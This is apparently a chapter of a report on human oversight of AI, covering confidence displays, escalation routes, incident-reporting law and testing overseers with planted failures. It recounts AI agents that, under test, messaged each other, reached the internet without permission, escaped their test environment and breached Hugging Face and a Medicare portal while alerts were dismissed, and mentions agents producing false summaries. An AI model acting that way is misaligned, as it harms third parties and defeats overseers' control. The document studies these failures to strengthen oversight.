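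Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't show how accurate the overseer would be without the AI. In the DeepMind study, unassisted raters were right on 67% of the doubtful sentences, so a typical rater would have done better to trust her own judgement than a verdict with a score of 60%. That score may still have looked like a reason to accept the verdict, since it meant the AI was more likely right than wrong. A display could show both the AI's accuracy and the overseers' unassisted accuracy if the organisation has measured them.

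### From paid raters to trained overseers

The raters in the DeepMind study differed from most professional overseers. Prolific had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts, and they bore no responsibility for the results. They could also look up the answers online. A radiologist can't look up online whether her patient is bleeding, so an AI that gathers evidence for her would have to use sources such as earlier scans and clinical notes.

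She also works alone, while the headline accuracy of 91.3% came from majority votes. If individual raters with evidence had decided the 280 doubtful sentences, overall accuracy would have been about 89.8%. That is still better than the AI's 87.7%, but the improvement is more than a third smaller.

The AI was also wrong unusually often, on about 40% of the doubtful sentences, which gave raters good reason to stay alert. An overseer who sees one error in several hundred outputs has the added problem of her attention slipping, and the study didn't test whether evidence would help with that.

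Professionals don't always resist bad advice better than lay people. The skin experiments suggest that clinicians do, but one of the experiments by Cecil and colleagues used human resources employees in place of students, and their work experience hadn't made them better at the task. Without advice, both groups were 68% accurate. Incorrect advice reduced accuracy to 56% for the employees and 58% for the students. Before choosing a display, a hospital therefore needs to measure how well its own radiologists detect the tool's errors without help, because it can't infer this from their qualifications.

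The best display, the threshold of 0.62 and the size of each effect may all be different for trained overseers. The tendency to sometimes follow a wrong verdict is more likely to apply to them too, because students, employees and paid raters all showed it in quite different tasks. It may harm the judgement of highly skilled overseers most, as it did with the experienced raters when the AI showed them all the information it had.

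The AI's abilities will also change. The DeepMind rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the sentences it checked dated from late 2023 and early 2024. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, and people might no longer be more accurate than the AI when its confidence is low. An organisation that replaces its model would have to check again which cases its overseers can improve, because routing by confidence has no benefit if there are none.

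## Passing signals between roles and to outside authorities

A radiologist who correctly overrules the CT tool protects one patient, but later patients are still exposed to the same error unless her override reaches someone who can repair or restrict the tool. Escalation means passing a case or signal to a role with more authority or different expertise. In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, an overseer may ask another layer to deal with a risk she can't handle herself, or may only give that layer more information. She should say which she means, because only a request for action needs someone to take over the case.

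### From an override to a report

Suppose the tool in the head CT example starts flagging harmless calcifications on images from a new scanner. The table shows how the signal from one override passes outward through the roles.

| Stage | What it adds | What it leaves out | Usual time | Who decides whether it goes further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The radiologist's judgement that the flag is wrong | Her reasons, unless she records them | Minutes | The radiologist |
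| Logged discrepancy | Software version, scanner, score and reason | Overrides that nobody logs | The same day | The radiologist, or software that forwards every override |
| Trend | The number of similar cases and of scans behind them | Most details of each case | A week to a month, or sooner after an incident | Senior radiologists and the safety team |
| Report to compliance or a regulator | The likely cause, the harm and the planned repair | Problems below the reporting threshold | Days after a serious incident, otherwise the next audit | The compliance officer, within limits set by law |

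Signals are most easily lost at the first handover. In the example by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists document clinically significant discrepancies where the rules require it, so a routine override may leave no record. Missing records can also hide a rise in errors. If radiologists report half of the tool's 20 false flags one month, then get busier and report only a quarter of 40 the next, the safety team sees 10 both months. Software can prevent this by automatically logging every override and letting the radiologist add a reason with one click.

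The safety team then has to decide whether a cluster reflects a real fault or chance. If the team meets monthly, a fault that begins the day after a meeting goes unreviewed for a month, and the decision takes another month if the team wants more data. Extra reviews after incidents or changes shorten the delay. For example, installing a new scanner could trigger a review before any complaints arrive.

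Compliance officers and regulators compare the tool with its approved use and certified performance, whereas radiologists judge it by what helps their patients. A regulator can do little with a note that the tool "flags too many calcifications". A useful report would give the false alarm rate the vendor certified (4%), the rate the hospital found on the new scanner (8%), and the number of scans the hospital checked.

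### Telling people what became of their reports

Information also has to go back to the people who report incidents. In the air traffic control example, controllers and supervisors report incidents upward, and the design, safety and legal teams tell them about changes in procedure. Some reports lead to new software features, but changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses them. A controller who reported a faulty prediction may have to keep using the same software for weeks, and needs to know what to do in the meantime.

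The radiologist likewise needs to know that someone received her report, whether her override was right, what will change, and how to treat similar flags until then. Knowing whether she was right matters most for her judgement, because if she rejected a flag on a real bleed, she learns nothing from the mistake unless somebody tells her. She should also get an answer when the team decides to change nothing, because otherwise she can't tell whether her report was rejected or lost.

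California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers of the most capable models to let employees report serious dangers anonymously. These developers must also send whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

### Where signals get lost

To explain a single override, the hospital may need the software version from the vendor, the scanner settings from the image archive and the final diagnosis from its reporting software. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information they need for monitoring. A common case number and synchronised clocks let investigators combine these records. The hospital has to require both in the vendor's contract, because records made without them may be impossible to match after an incident.

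Reports can also arrive without the context needed to judge them. "The AI missed a bleed" could mean that the tool read the scan and did not flag it, that a network fault kept the scan from reaching the tool, or that the radiologist rejected a correct flag. Each problem needs a different fix from a different team. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and who could act on a finding.

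Privacy limits how much context a sender can include. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can identify them. One solution is to send a short account with a case number and keep the full record for investigators with a legal right to see it.

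Commercial secrecy is harder to solve because the company that holds the evidence may not want to release it. Workshop participants complained that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. It therefore makes sense to leave reporting decisions to someone whose own project wouldn't suffer from a report.

A signal can also reach the right people without anyone acting on it. In the hiring example, the manager, the technician and the compliance officers, who judge whether reported problems are fairness issues, all report to one another and decide at their own discretion whether to intervene. Gaube and colleagues saw a risk in this case that neither of two overseers would take responsibility. The technician and the compliance officer are the most likely pair, because either can stop the AI. If ratings fall for applicants whose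 first language isn't English, the technician may wait for the compliance officer to decide whether it is a fairness issue, while the compliance officer waits for the technician to diagnose the problem.

Adding a second recipient can make action less likely. Suppose one overseer working alone acts on 90% of serious warnings. If two overseers each did so independently, at least one would act on 99% of them. But if each relaxes because the other is there and acts on only 60%, at least one would act on 84%. To prevent this, every case needs one named owner, who stays responsible until someone else explicitly accepts the case. If nobody accepts it by a deadline, the software can alert a manager or pause the system.

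### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, shows that OpenAI staff had received several warnings.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages and had reached the internet without permission | An internal team | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the messaging |
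| 27 June | Alert from a security monitoring tool | Incident responders and on-call staff | They traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Alert after a shared software service failed | Incident responders | They found a serious compromise and took the service offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, about its own data |
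| 19 July | New alert from the monitoring tool | OpenAI | It investigated, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files | Incident responders | They contacted Hugging Face and concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, the monitoring tool raised an alert, and people investigated and found the source. They let the test continue, and the leaders who could have taken a wider view didn't learn how significant the agents' messages were. A clear rule for when to stop a test and escalate might have helped more than another detector. It might not have prevented the attack, though, since the agents later found a different way out of the test environment. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

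Identifying the attacker required records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI later found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. The companies were in contact on 17 July but didn't connect these clues until 20 July.

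OpenAI has since changed how it responds to severe alerts. Its monitoring software is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when responders needed a reason to stop the test. Pausing by default is safer but disruptive if most alerts are false, so the rule depends on reserving pages for serious cases. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

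Outsiders have examined only part of this history. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood Research, which also published the report, lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the first observation in May and the days when OpenAI identified its agents, so the account of who knew what, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI.

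### How long the Medicare warning took

The second case shows how a warning to a government can be delayed. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the Australian government released on 23 November to reconstruct what happened next.

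OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September.

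The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded what had happened, and another 29 before it sent the email. The portal was online for about five days after that, so faster handling in Canberra would have made little difference.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also accepted that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

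The choice of contact affected how the agency handled the warning. OpenAI had reported a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia tested whether the flaw was real and rated the incident's impact as low. That rating may have been fair for the data involved, but it didn't settle who else in government should know that a company's AI agent had broken into a public system. When an adviser to the responsible minister asked on 19 September whether the AI Safety Institute was involved, the agency's security chief replied that it wasn't, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem.

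Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform those affected even when it has only partial information. KBC reports that the company alerted the government of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours. Early warnings will contain more mistakes, so the sender should separate what it knows from what it suspects and say when the next update will come.

### Logging and reporting duties

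The EU AI Act sets rules for both records and reports. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match. Both the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

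Six months of logs may not cover faults that people discover late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, about 11 months before the hearing. If it had kept logs for only six months, it would be unable to review nearly half of that period.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data about a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan. The hospital's discrepancies could be part of that data, so the vendor has a legal reason to ask for them. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The table compares Article 73 with the two US state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

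| Law | Who reports to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the authority in the country where the incident happened | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement |
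| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | A similar class of critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |

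The EU duties apply to high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the requirements for those systems. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so most incidents involving the CT tool, including injuries, would go through the reporting system for medical devices. The hospital's compliance officer needs to know before an incident which law applies, because the forms and recipients differ.

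Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which is what Kwon says OpenAI should have done. OpenAI took 29 days to notify Australia, which would have missed every deadline in the table. However, the Medicare breach might not have triggered any of these duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, while this was an unreleased model in a test, and most of California's categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A reporting deadline also doesn't shorten the time before a company notices an incident, which was the longest delay in the Medicare case. Information Age reports that Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

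### Auditors, embedded evaluators and boards

Reporting laws rely on a company to recognise an incident and decide that it is reportable. Auditors can look for incidents the company overlooked or dismissed, and Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. Alerts that staff closed without action are a good place for auditors to start, since they won't be on the company's own incident list.

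An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, could see such alerts while there is still time to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. The value of these promises depends on how much access the evaluators get. METR argues for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. An evaluator who already knew the company's systems could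 probably start faster than a team that arrives after an attack.

On 29 September, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

A board committee can't judge individual alerts, but it can change the rules, budgets and managers that determine how staff respond to them. Useful signals for the committee include the time between a first warning and a decision, the number of escalations that nobody accepted by the deadline, and a list of severe alerts after which work continued. Employees' reports of serious dangers are another, and SB 53 requires large developers to share these with their officers and directors at least every quarter. Regulators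 need similar figures with common definitions, so that they can tell whether one company has more incidents than another or just reports more.

Setting up a committee doesn't ensure these signals reach it. OpenAI already had a board-level Safety and Security Committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and even the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' messages in early July. A company that signs the accord still has to specify which warnings its committee will receive, how soon, and who will send them if the managers in between decide nothing is wrong.

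## Testing whether a set of signals works, and when none can

A hospital that has carefully chosen its signals, set alert thresholds and drawn up escalation routes may still not know whether its overseers catch more failures than before. To find out, it should both ask overseers what they need and test them with known failures, because overseers understand the work better than designers do but can't report errors they never noticed.

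### What overseers ask for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*) held four workshops in which people oversaw an AI system and then designed the screen they would have liked. Each workshop had three participants, either computer science students or psychology researchers, and all 12 had graded students' work before. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

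Most participants started by marking each answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, and realised only later that they couldn't finish this way. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits" because the page looked like an exam.

Afterwards, the groups discussed checking only some of the answers. They suggested those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worst, and those of students who had narrowly failed. They also considered choosing those that were easiest or most fun to check, which would make the job more pleasant but is a poor way to find errors. Many participants had felt bored or useless. One who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group.

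Participants wanted to know their role, to understand what the AI did well and badly, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other overseers and even with the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these four needs with SMART, a model of what makes work satisfying, to produce twelve design considerations.

| Part of the SMART model | Considerations | Idea from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
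| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningful contribution | A separate area for students close to the pass mark |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding the role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
| Autonomous | Choice of when to work; choice of method | Sorting and grouping, so overseers can decide what to check |
| Relational | Relationship to other overseers, to the people affected and to the AI | A shared board for odd or funny answers |
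| Tolerable | Manageable workload; no conflict between roles | Asking the AI to grade again instead of changing the mark |

These considerations can conflict. Giving the AI a human-like character may make the work less lonely but also make overseers more biased towards its answers. Showing the number of unchecked answers may push overseers back into grading everything. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark so that overseers wouldn't feel they had to go through them all. That suits someone who checks a sample, but an auditor then can't tell checked marks from unopened ones unless the software separately logs which marks were checked.

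The signals people ask for may not help them catch errors. The workshop participants wanted confidence scores and explanations, but explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. People also don't always perform best with the displays they prefer.

Faas and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to measure the effects of the twelve considerations. Their participants were new to overseeing AI and did it only briefly. Even so, workshops like these are a good source of ideas for signals, and they can reveal why a screen fails. A test might show that overseers missed half the errors, but the researchers had to talk with participants to learn that they thought their job was to grade.

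### Testing overseers with planted failures

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic did this when it showed testers a dangerous command partway through a session. A hospital could use the same method to compare two sets of signals:

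1. Decide what share of failures overseers have to catch for the system to be safe enough.
2. Collect failures with known answers, such as old scans on which the CT tool missed a bleed that a later scan confirmed.
3. Mix them with sound outputs in realistic work, without telling overseers which cases are part of the test.
4. Add or remove one signal and keep everything else the same. Each overseer works with both versions, and half of them start with the new one.
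5. Compare hits, false alarms, time to detection, correct interventions and workload.

The planted failures have to suit each role.

| Role | Planted failure | Correct intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting radiologist | An old scan with a bleed that the tool missed | Report the bleed |
| Clinical safety team | A copy of last month's records in which misses on one scanner have tripled | Stop using the tool on that scanner |
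| Compliance officer | A mock report of an injury that the hospital has to pass on | Send it to the right authority before the deadline |

Counting only the errors that reviewers catch can make a screen look better than it is. Suppose a new screen raises the radiologists' detection rate from 70% to 80%, but also raises the share of correct outputs they reject from 5% to 10%. The screen has made them more willing to reject outputs, but their ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones has hardly changed (d′ was 2.17 before and 2.12 after).

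The other measures show whether detecting a problem helps. A radiologist may spot a bleed too late, after signing the report, and a safety team may identify the right problem but overreact by suspending the tool everywhere. Workload matters because people may manage a demanding screen for an hour but not for a whole shift. The hospital can measure workload by timing each case and asking overseers how much effort the work took.

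Testers should both add signals to a basic screen and remove them from a full one. Adding signals one at a time can miss a pair that is useful only together, while removing them one at a time can make two duplicate signals both look useless.

When an overseer misses a planted failure, the testers should find out why. They can check the screen's log to see whether the signal arrived and whether she opened it, and they can ask her how she understood it.

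Planting a scan with a wrong output in live work takes time away from real patients, and the software has to withdraw it before another doctor acts on the report. A simulator is safer for air traffic control or insulin delivery. Planting also makes failures more common, and people tend to catch a larger share of failures when they are common, so the test will probably make overseers look somewhat better than they are. At the Würzburg error rate, a shift of 30 scans includes about 1.2 wrong outputs, and planting one more raises their share from about 4% to 7%.

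### How many planted failures are enough

Suppose radiologists catch 70% of the CT tool's errors, and the hospital wants to know whether a link to the patient's earlier scans would raise this to 80%. It plants 20 errors in cases with the link and 20 in cases without it. If the link does raise the rate to 80%, radiologists should catch about 16 errors with it and 14 without, but more than a quarter of such tests will still show no improvement.

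To work out how many errors to plant, the hospital can use a standard approximation, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates:

number per screen = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 reflects two common choices, a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one. For 70% and 80%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 errors per screen. This number depends heavily on the size of the improvement.

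| Detection rates to tell apart | Planted failures per screen |
|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | About 60 |
| 70% and 80% | About 290 |
| 70% and 75% | About 1,250 |

Testing both screens with 290 errors each takes 580 readings. Ten radiologists who each see one planted error per shift would need 58 shifts each. The hospital needs only 290 different scans, because one radiologist can read a scan on the old screen and a colleague can read the same scan on the new one. The formula assumes that every reading is independent, but one radiologist's results tend to be similar. Having every radiologist use both screens reduces this problem, because the hospital can compare each radiologist's results on the old screen with the same person's results on the new one.

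This kind of test is impractical for the safety team. If the team meets monthly and sees one planted trend at each meeting, reaching 290 would take 24 years. The hospital can instead replay several months of altered records in one afternoon. This can show whether the team looks at the right chart, agrees on what it means and knows who can restrict the tool, but it won't produce a precise detection rate.

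### Retiring alerts, retesting and checking the signal path

If an alert has gone off 200 times and nobody has ever acted on it, the organisation should first find out why. The alerts may have been real but been sent to someone with no authority to respond, in which case they should go to someone who has it. If the right person ignored real alerts, the display or their workload has to change.

The alert is a candidate for retirement only if someone has checked the 200 cases and found nothing wrong. Even then, up to 1.5% of such alerts could be real, which would make the alert worth keeping if missing a real problem is more than about 66 times as bad as a false alarm. A cautious way to retire an alert is to stop showing it but keep recording it for a few months, then compare the record with any known failures.

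An organisation should repeat its tests after a model update, because the new model may make errors that the old planted failures don't resemble. It should also retest when staff change or gain practice. In the DeepMind study, for example, quoted evidence helped people at first but made no measurable difference to more experienced raters. Each test needs new planted failures, since people may remember the old ones. A routine check with 60 failures could reveal a fall in detection from 90% to 70%, but would probably miss a fall to 80%.

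Between tests, the organisation can watch for signs that overseers are paying less attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much, disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect but ambiguous, since an overseer may review faster because she has become more skilled. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. If reviewers know that short reviews count against them, they may leave the page open while they do something else.

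The path that carries the signals from the AI system's log to the overseer's screen can also fail, so an empty alert list may mean either that nothing is wrong or that the path is broken. To tell the difference, software can send a simulated failure along the whole path every hour and raise an alarm if it doesn't arrive. A break will then go unnoticed for about an hour at most.

If the signals come from an AI agent, the organisation also has to check that the agent reports truthfully. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions, and giving it a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. An agent that produces a summary anyway can't be trusted to report its own failures. Gaube and colleagues add that attackers may target the oversight arrangements, so the people who can change the AI system shouldn't also control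 the only check on its signals.

### Why compliance is hard to test

A regulator has to decide whether oversight is effective without running a large experiment at every company. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2026) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not be effective, and experiments, which take far more resources and depend on context.

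An earlier version of the paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), gives examples of checks an auditor might take from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, such as whether there is a stop button, whether overseers have had adequate training, and whether they have been made aware that they tend to trust AI too much. A company could pass all three checks while its overseers missed most failures. All of Anthropic's testers could reject the dangerous command, but 86% approved it.

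Some of the Act's requirements concern a state of mind, which is difficult to measure. For example, overseers must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from MRI scans. Researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias. Experiments like this can estimate how much the bias affects decisions, but not whether overseers are aware of it. Awareness may not help much either, since warnings didn't stop people in the DeepMind study from following wrong verdicts.

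People don't agree on what it means to meet other requirements, such as fairness, and Langer and colleagues point out that a system can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. The right test also depends on the job. Someone who watches a self-driving car needs to stay alert for long periods, while someone who oversees credit decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. It is unclear how often to repeat a test, and whether a software update or a change of staff should call for a new one.

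Standards bodies are still working on more specific rules. Without them, companies can't be sure they comply, which is hardest on small firms with no compliance department. The lack of specific rules can also help a company with weak oversight, because it can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Writing down a target detection rate before testing makes this harder.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment if the checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss cases where the checklist gives a clear but wrong answer, as it would for a stop button that nobody presses in time. It would be safer to choose the method based on risk, using experiments for systems whose failures could kill or seriously harm people and checklists for the rest.

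*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that until the postponed high-risk duties apply in late 2027, only contracts can establish whether a human fallback works in practice. A hospital's contract could require the vendor to supply known failures for testing, and make payment depend on how many the hospital's own radiologists catch.

### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore give governments a false sense of security about using faulty algorithms. Green proposes that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, the agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

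Better signals can partly address the first objection. The DeepMind study suggests that human oversight can work if people are better than the AI at some cases and the organisation can identify those cases. Neither condition holds everywhere, so Green's demand for evidence in advance is still reasonable, and planted failures are one way to provide it.

Signals can't resolve the second objection. Suppose a city uses an algorithm to cut benefits for people who miss appointments, and the algorithm applies that rule perfectly. Even if the rule is unjust, an overseer will find no errors, however good her screen is. Elected officials and the public should decide whether the city uses the algorithm at all.

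Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight weakens the abilities it depends on. When an agent does the work, its overseer gets less practice, understands the situation less well and becomes less able to step in. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and the training favours agents whose plans are easy to approve without reading.

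The evidence for lasting damage is still limited. Much of it consists of self-reports of lost focus from people who use AI for their own work. Gaube and colleagues cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as a sign that skills can erode in safety-critical work, but the study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. The DeepMind raters seem to have improved with practice, but they had to judge each claim themselves, whereas someone who approves an agent's actions may do much less thinking. Whether overseers keep their skills may therefore depend on how much of the work they still do.

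Mitchell and colleagues consider three replies to their argument:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and expects the person to follow a plan of many steps as it unfolds. Agents are also improving faster than researchers can study their effects.
- **Better tools and transparency will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but point out that overseers need the same mental abilities to use an explanation. No screen can make up for hours of approving prompts or for a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.
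- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Training on users' preferences may not help, because users often prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

The second reply matters most for signal design. Good signals can save an overseer from searching a long log, but they can't maintain her skills. To keep skills up, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate jobs. They also recommend choosing overseers who don't benefit from approving the output. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of approvals has a reason to ignore even a perfect warning.

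Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that overseers need a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. An overseer above the threshold can check more than whether an output sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a task should stop or go to someone else. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. An overseer below the threshold can still approve outputs, but her approval provides little assurance that they are sound.

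The paper also argues that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. While the AI works well, nobody notices that the overseer has lost the ability to manage without it. More reliable AI doesn't remove the danger, because she gets less practice when failures are rare. This argument is plausible but theoretical, and in some jobs her ability may decline gradually. Regular testing would help show whether the decline is sudden or gradual.

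Each of the three abilities needs its own test. An organisation can plant errors in the AI's outputs to test whether an overseer can check them. To test whether she can reconstruct the reasoning, it can turn off the AI's explanations and ask her to find the assumption behind a wrong answer within a time limit. To test whether she knows when to stop, it can give her a case with essential evidence missing. If she does well only while the explanations are on the screen, adding more of them will hide the fact that she depends on them.

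### When no set of signals is enough

An organisation can sometimes work out before testing that no display will make human oversight sufficient. In the earlier example, AI agents take 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are bad, which makes about 300 bad actions a month. An overseer who catches 80% misses 60 a month. If the organisation can tolerate only one, she has to catch 299 out of 300. Even if she could, the organisation would have to plant about 900 failures and see her catch every one to prove it.

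Some systems also act too fast for human oversight. Gaube and colleagues note that people may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting agents in real time, and that these systems may need limits set before deployment.

The organisation then has to reduce what it asks of the overseer. If software blocked 95% of the bad actions, 15 a month would get past it, and she would have to catch 14 of them, or 93%. That may still be too difficult, since the actions that get past the software are often hard for people to recognise too. If she can't catch enough of them in a test, the organisation can restrict the agents to reversible actions, and it shouldn't use them for work that requires irreversible ones.
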